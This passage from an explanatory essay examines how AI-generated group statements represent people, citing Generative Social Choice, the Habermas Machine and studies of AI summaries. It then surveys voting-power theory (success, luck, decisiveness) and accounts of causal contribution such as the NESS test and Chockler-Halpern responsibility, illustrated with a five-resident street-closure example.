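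Resemblance raises the question of how much of a text each side should get. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact answer for a slate, a short list of statements that each express a complete viewpoint. A slate isn't a group statement, because no single text in it represents everybody, but the paper's guarantee states precisely what a group of like-minded people can expect.

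They start from a score for how accurately and completely a statement captures a person's view, so what they measure is match. Everyone is then paired with one statement, and each statement gets an equal number of people, or as near as the numbers allow. With n people and k statements, any n/k people are enough to deserve a statement. The slate provides "balanced justified representation" if some such pairing leaves no group S, possible statement α and score θ for which all of these hold:

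- S has at least n/k members;
- every member of S would give α a score of θ or more;
- every member of S gives her own statement a score below θ.

Suppose the six residents are the four supporters of the closure, Eve, and Fay, who agrees with Eve. With three statements on the slate, two people are enough to make it fail. All three statements support the closure, and residents score them from 1 to 5. Eve and Fay give the statements assigned to them a 1, but both would give a 5 to "Keep the street open so that the shops get their deliveries," so the slate fails. If the council replaces one of the three with that statement, the slate passes, with two statements for the four supporters and one for the two opponents.

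Fish and colleagues build a slate using a language model, which predicts how a person would score a statement she hasn't seen and also writes new statements. In each round of our example, the model writes the statement whose second-highest score among the remaining residents is as high as possible. The algorithm adds this statement to the slate, assigns it to the two remaining residents who like it most, and leaves those two out of later rounds.

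The algorithm can't leave both Eve and Fay with statements they score below 5. Consider the round in which it first set one of them aside. Both were still available when that round began, so the model could have written a statement that two people would score 5. Since it looks for the highest possible second-best score, both people set aside in that round must have given their statement a 5, and at least one of them was Eve or Fay. The argument works for any group that is large enough, provided that the model does both jobs perfectly.

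The guarantee does little for a lone dissenter. In the original group of five, Eve has no claim when the slate has three statements, because one person is fewer than 5/3. She would have a claim only if the slate had five statements, one for each resident.

It also protects groups better than it protects their members. By Fish and colleagues' definition, a coalition is "ignored" only if every member falls below the same score. Suppose Dev joined Eve and Fay, leaving three residents on each side. Two statements for the closure and one against would still pass, although one of the three opponents would be paired with a statement she rejects. No one else would be dissatisfied, so she would have nobody to form a group with.

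The guarantee also does not require anyone to have influenced the statements. An official who never read the opinions could satisfy it by guessing the right ones.

Fish and colleagues' pilot came close to showing representation without influence. They collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents and used them to produce a slate of five statements. They then recruited another 100 residents, who had supplied none of those opinions, and divided them equally among the five statements. Of this second group, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well".

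Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. A group's share of the words then has to reflect its share of the people. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. A slate with one equally long statement for each side would match everyone's view, but a reader would think opinion was evenly divided. Under their rule, with a limit of 100 words, the majority gets 90 and the dissenter gets 10. They also showed that the guarantee weakens only gradually when the language model makes mistakes.

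### What people thought of the Habermas Machine's statements

The Habermas Machine writes one text for the whole group, so it can't give each side a statement of its own. Tessler and colleagues measured endorsement of its texts by asking, "do you personally agree with this statement?" This is closer to asking whether the text matches a person's own view. Eve could answer no and still accept the text as the group's.

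To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. The 56% measures only which of two statements people preferred, and someone can prefer one without feeling that either represents her.

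A panel of 155 people who were not group members found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's perspective. They found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view, meaning whether they mentioned it.

After each round in the main experiments, participants also chose the text that best expressed their current perspective. In about two thirds of cases, they picked the final group statement over their own original opinion. This choice measures whether the statement matched the view they held at the end. A statement can match that view because it changed the person's mind, and in 30% of cases people said they had moved closer to the group's opinion.

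The position ratings show the same movement. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement by the gap between the percentages of its members on each side of an issue. This gap rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. There was no such rise among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without the machine. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. If Eve had moved from −3 to neutral by the end, she would appear better represented in a survey taken then than in a comparison with her original paragraph.

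In another experiment, 245 people in 50 groups read a first statement and wrote critiques of it. They then rated and ranked new statements, some from a version of the machine that was given the critiques and some from a version that was not. The statements that used the critiques ranked higher, again after allowing for length.

This is good evidence that the critiques together influenced the text in a direction people liked. It resembles a bloc test, except that the researchers left out everyone's critiques and kept their original opinions. It can't show whether Eve's critique alone would have changed anything. Since participants only ranked and rated the results, it also doesn't show whether the new text matched or mentioned her view.

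Surveys in the article's supplementary materials found that participants felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These answers measure perceived influence. Ana might sincerely report having influenced the statement because she recognises her reason in the first sentence, even though she had no influence by the removal test.

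### How much weight minorities had

Tessler and colleagues also estimated how far the statements leaned towards the minority. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they did the same with a sentence in favour and a sentence against, then scored each text's position by its place along the line between the two. For participants' own opinions, these scores correlated at 0.64 with the ratings people gave, so they captured stance fairly well but far from perfectly.

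The researchers then looked for the weights on individual opinions, adding up to one, that best reproduced the group statement's score. The minority weight was the sum of the weights of everyone on the less popular side. About 77% of the 1,047 rounds began with some disagreement. Minorities averaged 29% of the group, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

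Dividing each side's weight by its share of the group gives the weight per head. In the first statements this is 1 for both the minority (0.29/0.29) and the majority (0.71/0.71). After the critiques it is 1.24 for the minority (0.36/0.29) and 0.90 for the majority (0.64/0.71), so each minority member counted for about 1.4 times as much as each majority member. In a group of five, where an equal weight would be 0.20, that is roughly 0.25 for a minority member and 0.18 for a majority member.

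The minority weight of 0.36 has a standard error of 0.03, so any value from 0.30 to 0.42 is plausible, and the ratio per head could be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.8. The calculation also treats an average over differently divided groups as if it described one group.

A member's fitted weight doesn't show how well the statement matches their opinion. With equal weights, a statement for Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eve would stand at +1. If Eve counted 1.4 times as much as each of the others, it would stand at about +0.7. Ana would find that lukewarm, and the statement would still favor the side Eve opposes. Tessler and colleagues found that 96% of group statements scored within the range of their members' opinions. That shows compromise, but a statement that falls between two members' opinions may match neither.

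A fitted weight also differs from a removal shift. In the earlier example of the average, Ana and Eve can have equal weights even though removing Eve moves the result four times as far as removing Ana. A fitted weight may not reflect any influence at all. For example, a machine could ignore its input and print the same neutral text, with a score of 0, for every group. If each group had four people at +2 and one at −3, or four at −2 and one at +3, the analysis would give the minority a weight of 0.4, twice its share of the group, because 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0. Yet removing any participant, or everyone on one side, would not change the text.

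The experiment with the critiques shows that the Habermas Machine uses its input, and only an experiment of that kind could show this.

The score also measures only how far a text leans for or against. Removing the sentence about vans could leave it almost unchanged. A clause reporting that one member opposes the closure might move the score towards Eve's position, even if the view the text attributes to the group stayed the same. The 0.36 could therefore reflect a softer statement of the group's view, more mentions of dissent, or both.

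### Objections to the Habermas Machine

An average weight can't protect a particular minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects to the machine's use of the Schulze method because it readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. If more than half the voters rank one set of drafts above all the others, the winner always comes from that set. In a group of five, three members could therefore get a draft that the other two rank last.

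The alternative proposed there would guarantee minorities some influence in every possible group by letting them avoid the statements they disagree with most. Since the 1980s, voting theorists have studied rules of this kind, which let a fifth of the voters strike out roughly a fifth of the options. Eve could use such a rule to block a draft that dismissed the shops' deliveries, but probably not every draft that supported the closure. The rule would not ensure that the final statement matched her view or even mentioned it.

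In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine doesn't allow a discussion to end with people recognising that they can't agree. He also thinks it reduces participants to writing and rating opinions in private, when they should be defending them to one another. He accuses the designers of treating fairness as maximising preferences. That charge fits their 2022 system, which added up predicted approval, better than it fits the Habermas Machine, which counts rankings.

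Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions rather than only a single view. So the machine could in principle have written "Four of us support… One of us opposes…". Palomo Hernández still has a point, because the procedure always selects a winning statement. Participants can rank a statement last but can't decide as a group to issue none.

Another critic, Volpe (2025, as summarised by Zaghouani), thinks the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. For Habermas, openness to agreement is a condition of the right kind of discussion, not its goal. If Volpe is right, a high agreement rating isn't evidence of good deliberation, though it may still be evidence that the statement matches the raters' views.

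The original team ran the closest thing to a replication. They worked with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for citizens' assemblies, to bring together 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, all the groups discussed the same nine questions. Participants agreed with the statements about as strongly as in the earlier experiments, and agreement within groups rose again. The main article gives no separate minority weight for the assembly.

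### Judging a text that other people shaped

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, looked at AI-written summaries of public opinion, which report what people think without presenting it as the view of a single "we". The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from US residents, 300 on each of ten questions. Five language models summarised samples of these opinions, producing 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

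One of these was representativeness, or how far the summary reflected the rater's perspective. A summary can reflect a view just by reporting it, so this mostly measures whether the view was mentioned. Raters also said whether they would approve of policymakers using the summary to make decisions. That is closer to endorsement, though someone could approve of a fair summary without feeling that it speaks for her.

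The raters came from a separate pool and their own opinions were not in the summaries, so they were judging how well a text represented them when they had had no influence on it. Someone with a common view could still give a high rating because others had written much the same thing. Some samples contained only ten opinions, so someone with a rare view might give a low rating because nobody in the sample shared it, rather than because the model had summarized the sample badly.

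To compare 18 models, Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller one to predict these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. This automated judge scored each summary against the opinions used to write it, so here a low score can't mean that the view was missing from the input. Every model's summaries scored lower on representativeness for minority opinions. The average gap across the ten questions was about 0.036, compared with 0.001 when the researchers picked "minorities" at random. One point on the raters' five-point scale is 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the gap is about 0.3 of a rater's point.

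Those minorities were not necessarily outvoted. On yes-or-no questions, software looked for unusual opinions within each side, so it would have picked out Eve only if her reasons were unusual among opponents of the closure. On the open question of how AI had changed people's lives, it picked out someone who used AI to help brew kombucha.

For each of two questions, Zhu and colleagues also asked 1,000 new people whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Among those who said yes, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs, or about 0.6 of a point, and about 0.02 on AI. Fewer than one in ten people counted as a minority by both methods. The Habermas Machine study defined minorities by which side of the issue they were on, so its finding that minorities carried extra weight doesn't conflict with these results.

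Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) write in *Position* that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. They cite Zhu and colleagues, among others, for this claim and didn't retest it.

The judge is not very reliable. On the original ten questions, its representativeness scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with people's ratings, though this was better than the general-purpose language models the researchers tried. It may also be less accurate about rare opinions, since it saw few of them in training, and that could explain some of the gap. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, the correlation fell to 0.20. A council's question about a high street would also be new, so the council would do better to ask Eve whether the summary reflected her view.

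## Success, luck and decisiveness in voting theory

If the council had asked the five residents for a yes or a no instead of a paragraph, Ana could have answered both of her questions with a number. Voting theorists call her successful if the outcome is the one she voted for, whether or not it depended on her vote. They call her decisive if changing her vote alone would have changed the outcome, and lucky if she is successful but not decisive. Each of these has a probability, which depends on the voting rule and on how the others are likely to vote.

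### From Penrose to Barry

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, connected success and decisiveness in 1946, when he asked how a world assembly should divide votes among nations of different sizes. He measured a voter's power by how far her chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, and noted that this excess is half her chance of being decisive. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the field, report that mainstream writers hardly mentioned him until the late 1990s. Meanwhile, others rediscovered his ideas one by one.

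In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the Shapley value to divide power among voters as if it were a prize. Felsenthal and Machover object that the result of a vote usually affects everybody, including the losing side, and that shares of a fixed total can't show when a rule gives every voter more influence. With five voters, each gets a share of 1/5 under both majority rule and unanimity. But if all combinations of votes are equally likely, each voter's chance of being decisive is 3/8 under majority rule and only 1/16 under unanimity.

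John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, took up the subject in 1965, after the Supreme Court had ruled that one person's vote should be worth as much as another's. He counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the result by changing his own vote. Dividing that count by the total number of combinations gives the probability that the legislator is decisive when every combination is equally likely. This probability is the Banzhaf value from the data markets, applied to voting.

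The political scientist Douglas Rae studied success in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), which asked how many members of a community must agree before a policy binds everyone. He looked for the rule that would least often disappoint a typical member, either by defeating a policy she supported or by adopting one she opposed. He conjectured that simple majority rule does best among rules that treat all voters alike, and Michael Taylor proved it the same year.

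In 1980 the British political philosopher Brian Barry asked in the title of an article, "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" He supplied the names and the equation that theorists still use:

success = decisiveness + luck.

Barry also dismissed Banzhaf's index as a "mere gimmick". Felsenthal and Machover point out that, when votes are equally likely, Barry's own measure of decisiveness is the one Penrose defined in 1946, and that Banzhaf's index follows from Penrose's measure.

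### Five voters under majority rule

Suppose each resident votes yes with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Ana is decisive when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of their votes, so her decisiveness is 0.375. She is lucky when at least three of the four vote as she does, which happens in 5 of the 16, so her luck is 0.3125. Her success is the sum of these, 0.6875.

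Now suppose the closure is popular and each resident votes yes with probability 0.8. The other four split evenly less often, with probability 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.1536. The result is much more likely to match Ana's vote without depending on it.

| Voter | Decisiveness | Luck | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, yes with probability 0.5 | 0.3750 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 |
| Anyone, yes with probability 0.8 | 0.1536 | 0.6608 | 0.8144 |
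| At 0.8, someone who votes yes | 0.1536 | 0.8192 | 0.9728 |
| At 0.8, someone who votes no | 0.1536 | 0.0272 | 0.1808 |

Greater agreement makes everyone more successful on average and less decisive, but the success is uneven. In the last two rows, a yes voter gets her way 97% of the time and a no voter 18% of the time. Both are decisive equally often, because decisiveness depends only on how the other four have voted. If the council reported only how often members are decisive, it would tell Ana and Eve that they were in the same position.

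Real committees can agree far more than this. In *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings*, Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2025) looked at nearly 800 votes in the Council of the European Union between 2017 and 2024 that required only a qualified majority. About 81% of the motions would also have passed under a unanimity rule. Presumably, in most of those votes every government that voted yes was successful and none was decisive.

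### Why the two looked like one quantity

When all combinations of votes are equally likely, success and decisiveness are tied together by an identity, which follows from Penrose's remark:

2 × success = 1 + decisiveness.

For the five residents at 0.5, this gives 2 × 0.6875 = 1.375. When Ana is decisive, she is certain to be on the winning side. When she isn't, the others have already settled the outcome, and she agrees with it half the time because she is equally likely to vote either way. If D is her decisiveness, her success is D + (1 − D)/2, and doubling that gives 1 + D.

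So under this assumption, anyone who knows a voter's decisiveness can calculate her success, and a rule that increases one increases the other. In 1979, Pradeep Dubey and Shapley described Rae's index as "nothing but the Banzhaf index in disguise". As late as 2004, Madeleine Hosli and Moshé Machover wrote that the two concepts were virtually identical and differed only in scale.

The identity fails at 0.8, where twice Ana's success is 1.6288 and one plus her decisiveness is 1.1536. When she isn't decisive, at least three of the other four voters are nearly always in favour, and she usually is too, so she agrees with the outcome in 78% of those cases instead of half.

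In *Success versus decisiveness*, Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano (2004) proved that the identity holds for every voter under every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. The proof starts by comparing two rules that treat Ana differently. Let a be the probability that all five residents vote yes, b the probability that everyone except Ana does, and q the probability that Ana votes no.

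Under a rule that requires unanimity, Ana is decisive whenever the other four vote yes, so her decisiveness is a + b. She succeeds if everybody votes yes or if she votes no, so her success is a + q. The identity then requires

2(a + q) = 1 + a + b.

Under a rule that ignores Ana and passes the proposal when the other four all vote yes, her decisiveness is zero. She succeeds in the same cases as before, except when she alone votes no, so her success is a + q − b. The identity now requires

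2(a + q − b) = 1.

Both equations can be true only if a = b. A unanimous yes must therefore be as likely as everyone but Ana voting yes. Laruelle and colleagues then repeat the argument for every voter and for combinations with fewer and fewer yes votes, so changing one vote never changes the probability. Since changing votes one at a time can lead from any combination to any other, all combinations must be equally likely.

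Even then, decisiveness doesn't show how a voter's chance of getting the result she wants depends on which way she votes. If the council required unanimity and each resident voted yes with probability 0.5, Ana's decisiveness would be 1/16 whichever way she voted. But a proposal she opposed would always fail, while one she supported would pass only one time in 16.

### Which of the two matters to a voter

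This difference is central to Laruelle and colleagues' case for success. They compared three rules proposed for a 25-member Council of the European Union, again treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A proposal would pass 3.6% of the time under the rule agreed at Nice in 2000, 14.8% under a Spanish proposal, and 22.5% under the rule suggested by the Convention on the Future of Europe.

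Under the Nice rule, a proposal that Germany supported would pass 6.3% of the time, and one that it opposed would fail 99.2% of the time. Under the Convention's rule, the figures are 37.9% and 93.0%. A government should therefore prefer the Nice rule if it mainly wants to avoid having decisions imposed on it, and the Convention's rule if it wants the Union to act. Germany's decisiveness is about 0.06 under the Nice rule and 0.31 under the Convention's rule, whether it votes yes or no, so this measure doesn't distinguish between getting proposals passed and blocking them.

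They also think that theorists chose decisiveness for a poor reason, which is that it is closer to the ordinary idea of power. A person who recommends a voting rule needs to know what is worth having, and voters care more about getting the outcome they want than about being crucial to it. They cite a practitioner, Axel Moberg, who doubted that governments at the Nice negotiations had sought power in the theorists' sense. He thought the governments wanted to protect essential national interests together with like-minded countries, whether or not their own votes were pivotal.

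Defenders of decisiveness can reply that success doesn't measure what the rule gives a voter. Suppose the council forgets to invite a lodger in the high street, who would also have voted yes with probability 0.8. Her decisiveness is zero, but the outcome will still match her preference 77% of the time, compared with 81% for a resident who votes. Her success would hardly show that the council had left her out.

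Power is also an ability, which people can have without using. Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, define it as the ability to bring about an outcome despite the actual or possible resistance of others. When support for the closure rises from 50% to 80%, Ana's chance of being decisive falls from 0.375 to 0.1536, but she has lost no part of her vote. This is a reason to judge a rule by calculating decisiveness as if votes for and against were equally likely, even though in real votes they rarely are. Banzhaf made the same distinction between the power inherent in a rule and the power a person actually has.

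The dispute may matter less than it appears for choosing between rules in advance. Hörner and colleagues modelled votes on several options among the ten largest shareholders of companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms. They found that the standard indices of power in yes-or-no votes predicted quite well how much a larger holding would increase a shareholder's success. But the preferences were hypothetical and drawn from standard distributions, so a known dissenter can't use the result to work out how often she will lose.

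Neither success nor decisiveness alone is enough to judge a complaint. The lodger has good reason to object that the council left her out, even if she always likes the results, but her complaint would be hard to see from success alone. Eve has a vote and the same decisiveness as Ana, so decisiveness alone would make it hard to see why she might object to losing almost every time.

### Is "luck" the right word?

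Luck has two technical meanings in voting theory. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote Barry's definition of it as the probability of getting what one wants without trying. Barry defined decisiveness as how much trying adds to that probability. If Ana stayed at home, everyone else was equally likely to vote either way, and a coin toss settled ties, the outcome would still match her wishes half the time. By Barry's definitions, her luck is 0.5 and her decisiveness 0.1875. Laruelle and colleagues assume that she votes, and count as luck the cases in which she gets the outcome she wants but didn't need to vote for it. This gives her a luck of 0.3125 and a decisiveness of 0.375. Both pairs add up to 0.6875.

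Van den Brink and Steffen distinguish "action luck", when a person votes and wins without being decisive, from "brute good luck", when she gets what she wants without acting at all. In one of their examples, a seagull drops a diamond into the lap of a sunbather who wanted to be rich. In their terms she is satisfied but not successful, because she didn't attempt anything. When everybody has to vote at the same time, and votes as she wishes, success and satisfaction always coincide. They can differ in an organisation where a junior official can reject a proposal before her superior sees it, because the superior may be satisfied with the rejection without having done anything to bring it about.

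Neither meaning sounds much like luck when applied to people who always win. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev always vote together. Under majority rule, each is successful with probability 1 and decisive with probability 0, so by the equation all their success is luck.

The political scientist Keith Dowding calls people with this kind of advantage "systematically lucky", meaning that the structure of their society gets them what they want without their having to act. His main example is capitalists, whose interests governments often protect for their own electoral reasons. He wants to prevent what he calls the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, other people must be stopping them. For example, Eve may lose every vote on the street even though Ana has done nothing to her.

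Lukes and Haglund think that calling luck systematic stretches the idea too far. A person can win a lottery by luck, but if her interests match the outcome year after year, something must be producing the match, and calling it luck doesn't explain what. They also deny that power has to be deliberate. Investors constrain politicians merely by doing their normal business, since the economy affects the next election. Countries with a social democratic history, such as those in Scandinavia, distribute income quite differently from other capitalist countries, which suggests that political choices have shaped the supposed luck.

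Barry himself came to disagree with Dowding. In *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003), he argued that people can deny capitalists' collective power over governments only by placing arbitrary limits on the concept of power. The four residents are in a similar position, since none of them can change the result alone but together they can pass or block any proposal.

Dowding's warning still holds among the residents, since Ana didn't arrange for her neighbours to agree with her. But "luck" is a poor description of what the council did, because it decided whom to invite, what to ask and which rule to use. If it had invited the shopkeepers as well, Eve might have been in the majority. "Success without decisiveness", which Laruelle and colleagues suggest as the strictly accurate term, describes Ana's position without implying that chance put her there or that anybody is to blame when the same minority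 keeps losing.

### From votes to texts

In a yes-or-no vote, a decisive voter is always successful, provided that extra support never defeats a proposal. If changing her vote would have changed the result, the result must have matched her vote. Barry's equation, in the form that Laruelle and colleagues use, depends on this. But a member can be decisive about part of a group statement without being successful. Eve was decisive about the sentence on vans, but the statement supports the closure she opposes.

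Hörner and colleagues note that in votes on three or more options, too, a person's vote may determine which option wins when she dislikes all of them. Voting can even leave her worse off. Any procedure designed to choose the option that beats every other head to head is open to the no-show paradox, in which some voters would have got a better result by not voting. The Habermas Machine uses one such procedure, the Schulze method, although the general proof concerns groups larger than five. Eve would be in a similar position if her paragraph led an AI system to dismiss her fears.

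Barry's original definitions carry over better, because they compare what a person gets with what she would have got without taking part. Selck and Steunenberg (2004) asked his question about the European Parliament in *Between Power and Luck*. They measured how close laws came to what the Parliament wanted, and used models of law-making to separate the Parliament's power from the similarity of its views to those of other institutions. They found that it had been rather influential under co-decision, in which it legislates jointly with the Council.

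The council could do the same with the average of the residents' positions, which was +1. Ana, at +2, is 1 point away from the average and would have been 1.25 points away without her input. Her input therefore brought the result 0.25 points closer to her, and the rest of her closeness to it is due to the others. Eve, at −3, is 4 points away and would have been 5 points away without her input. She gained more from taking part than Ana did but still ended up much further from the result. When the result is a text, the gain can be negative, and so can what Barry called decisiveness.

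When there are more than two possible results, success also needs a definition. Hörner and colleagues use two measures, the probability that a person's favourite option wins and the average position of the winner in her ranking. If all voters have equal weight, letting each vote for one option maximises the chance that a voter's favourite wins. The Borda method, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, produces the best average position. In a particular case, the choice of method can determine the winner. In their example, three shareholders with 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes choose among five candidates for chief executive, and each candidate wins under one of five common methods.

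In the Habermas Machine's count, the winning draft about the high street was Ana's first choice of the three and Eve's second. Eve failed if success means getting her first choice, but she did moderately well if it is measured by how high she ranked the winner. Her ranking only compares the three drafts, though, so she may reject even the one she put second.

The equal-probability assumption doesn't carry over to written input. Five residents can cast yes-or-no votes in 32 ways, and three options allow only six strict rankings per person, but nobody can list every paragraph Eve might write and treat them all as equally likely. To estimate how often a system's statements match people's views, and how often one person's input makes the difference, researchers would have to run it on actual groups. The results would depend on those groups as well as on the system. If Ana moved to another street,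 her views could go from usually matching the group's statement to rarely matching it, even if the software stayed the same.

Success in a vote corresponds only to match, not to endorsement or mention. If a statement accurately reported Eve's opposition, it would represent her, but her success on the closure would still be zero.

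## Whether people who agree cause the statement together

Voting theorists would say that Ana succeeded without being decisive, which leaves open whether she helped cause the result. When the aggregator was a median, removing any one of the four people at +2 changed nothing, but removing all four moved the result by five points. That shift is hard to explain if none of the four made a difference.

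Suppose the council asks residents to vote yes or no on closing the street, and closes it if at least three vote yes. Everyone votes at the same time. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev vote yes, and Eve votes no.

### When no single vote made the difference

By the but-for test, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If Ana had voted no, the closure would still have passed by three votes to two, and the same is true of Ben, Chloe and Dev. If Eve had voted yes, it would have passed unanimously. So by this test, none of the five votes caused the closure.

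In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on the same kind of dependence. Andreas and Guenther (2022) note that his theory also fails to identify a cause when an outcome is overdetermined.

In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) describe three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree. Two people would be enough to lift the trunk, but all three lift it. By the but-for test, no walker's lifting helped to cause the rescue. Braham and van Hees consider this result clearly unsatisfactory.

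Perhaps the group caused the closure and no individual did. The four supporters pass the but-for test together, since the closure would have failed if they had all voted no. But Ana, Ben and Eve also pass the test together, even though Eve voted against it. If all three had stayed at home, the closure would have got only two yes votes and failed. We need some way to tell which members of a group had a part in the result.

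### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Many legal theorists use the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré formulated it in 1959, and Richard Wright later developed it. As Braham and van Hees state it, an action caused an outcome if it belongs to a set of things that actually happened, and that set was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without the action.

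The yes votes of Ana, Ben and Chloe were enough to close the street, but Ben's and Chloe's votes alone would not have been enough. Ana's vote is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so are the other three yes votes. Eve's vote is not a cause, because any set of votes that includes hers and is enough to close the street would still be enough without it.

The test still measures what difference Ana made, but within a group of three instead of the whole group. It excludes Dev's vote, which hid her contribution.

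Voters on the winning side don't always pass this test. In another example from Braham and van Hees, five voters have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs 51. The first three vote for it. The first two have 55 votes together, and the third can't reach 51 with only one of them, so the third voter made no causal contribution. If the fourth had also voted in favour, the first, third and fourth would have had 65 votes, and the third voter's 15 would have been necessary for those three to reach 51. So an extra supporter can make another voter's vote a cause. In the removal test, by contrast, Eve lost her influence when Fay joined her.

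Braham and van Hees also use the NESS test to measure how much each person contributed. An action is either necessary to a given set or not, but it may be necessary to more sets than another action is. They count the sets that needed each person's action and divide by the total for everybody. In the high street, there are four trios of yes voters and each supporter belongs to three of them, so each has 3/12, or a quarter, of the total contribution. Eve has none. If all five residents had voted yes, each would have a fifth.

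A strict count includes only minimal sets, in which every member is necessary. A looser count also includes sets with unnecessary members, as long as the person being assessed is necessary. The two counts give the same shares in the high street, but not in a committee where either the chair's vote alone or any three of the other four votes can pass a motion. If all five vote for it, the chair belongs to only one minimal set, herself alone, while each of the others belongs to three. The strict count gives the chair 1/13 and the others 3/13 each, even though she could have passed the motion alone. The looser count gives her 11/23 and the others 3/23 each. Braham and van Hees prefer the looser count for this reason, and show that it is a version of the Banzhaf index applied to the votes actually cast. They decline to use the Shapley value because they doubt that its rule for adding up shares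 makes sense for a single event.

They also show that a person can contribute to an outcome without being able to prevent it. One firm dumps two litres of a toxin into a river and another dumps half a litre, when one litre is enough to kill all the fish. The second firm's half litre wouldn't have killed the fish by itself, and withholding it wouldn't have saved them, but the firm's share of the contribution is a fifth. Ana, similarly, couldn't have stopped the closure.

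Not everybody accepts that one cause can contribute more than another. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) takes up the question again, using the paper itself as the example. If causes don't contribute in degrees, the NESS test would still count Ana as a cause, but it would make no sense to say that she contributed a quarter.

### Votes as combining forces

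The philosopher Alvin Goldman used a similar idea in *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999). He compared votes to forces that combine, as when several people push a car. Brennan and Sayre-McCord explain in *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) that he treats a vote as a contributory cause if it belongs to any minimally sufficient set. Every vote for the winner is therefore a contributory cause, even in a landslide.

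Treating votes as forces also gives the losing votes a causal role. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), a blog post on Goldman's argument, explains that votes against the winner "counteract" the votes for it. Eve's vote against the closure is like pushing the car back while the other four push it forwards. She didn't cause the closure, but she acted on the process that produced it, which fits Kolodny's view that an outvoted person still has contributory influence.

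An average fits this view even better than a vote does. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev each contribute 2 to the sum of the five positions and Eve contributes −3, for a total of 5. Even the sixth resident at exactly +1, who had no marginal influence, would add 1 to the sum.

Richard Tuck, a political theorist at Harvard, takes a narrower view in *Free Riding* (2008), where he counts only the votes that actually settled the matter. If the residents voted aloud in alphabetical order, Chloe's would be the third yes and would settle it, so Dev's would come too late to be a cause. If nobody knew the order, each supporter would have a 3/4 chance of being among the first three. Brennan and Sayre-McCord instead calculate this chance from the number of votes needed to beat those actually cast against. With a million voters and 60% for the winner, it is about two thirds. In the high street it would be a half,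 because two of the four yes votes would be enough to beat Eve's no.

### How many changes would make Ana decisive

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that looks for dependence under altered circumstances. In outline, Ana's vote caused the closure if three conditions hold:

- she voted that way and the closure passed;
- we can set some of the other facts so that changing her vote would change the outcome, while keeping her vote would preserve it, even if we return any of the remaining facts to what they actually were;
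- no part of the supposed cause is superfluous.

If Ben had voted no, the closure would have passed by three to two, and Ana could have defeated it by changing her vote. Her vote is therefore a cause of the closure. Eve's vote is not a cause, because no such change would make the closure depend on her vote against it.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), turned this definition into a measure. If k is the smallest number of other changes that would make a person decisive, her degree of responsibility is

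1/(k + 1).

Someone who isn't a cause has a degree of 0. Ana needs one other vote to change before hers is decisive, so she and the other three supporters each have a degree of 1/2, and Eve has 0. After a unanimous vote, two others would have to switch first, so each of the five would have 1/3. In a group of 100 that needs 51 yes votes and gets 99, each supporter has a degree of 1/49.

Each number measures how close a person was to being decisive, not that person's share of a total. Four people at 1/2 each add up to 2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later restatement, also warns that the measure doesn't behave like a probability. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also note that under a standard principle of American tort law, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink when someone else also caused the injury.

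The table compares these accounts with the removal test applied to an average, where the yes voters are at +2 and the no voter is at −3.

| Test or account | Each of the four supporters, 4–1 | Eve, 4–1 | Each of the five, 5–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| NESS test | cause | not a cause | cause |
| Share of sufficient sets | 1/4 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Combining forces | pushes for | pushes against | pushes for |
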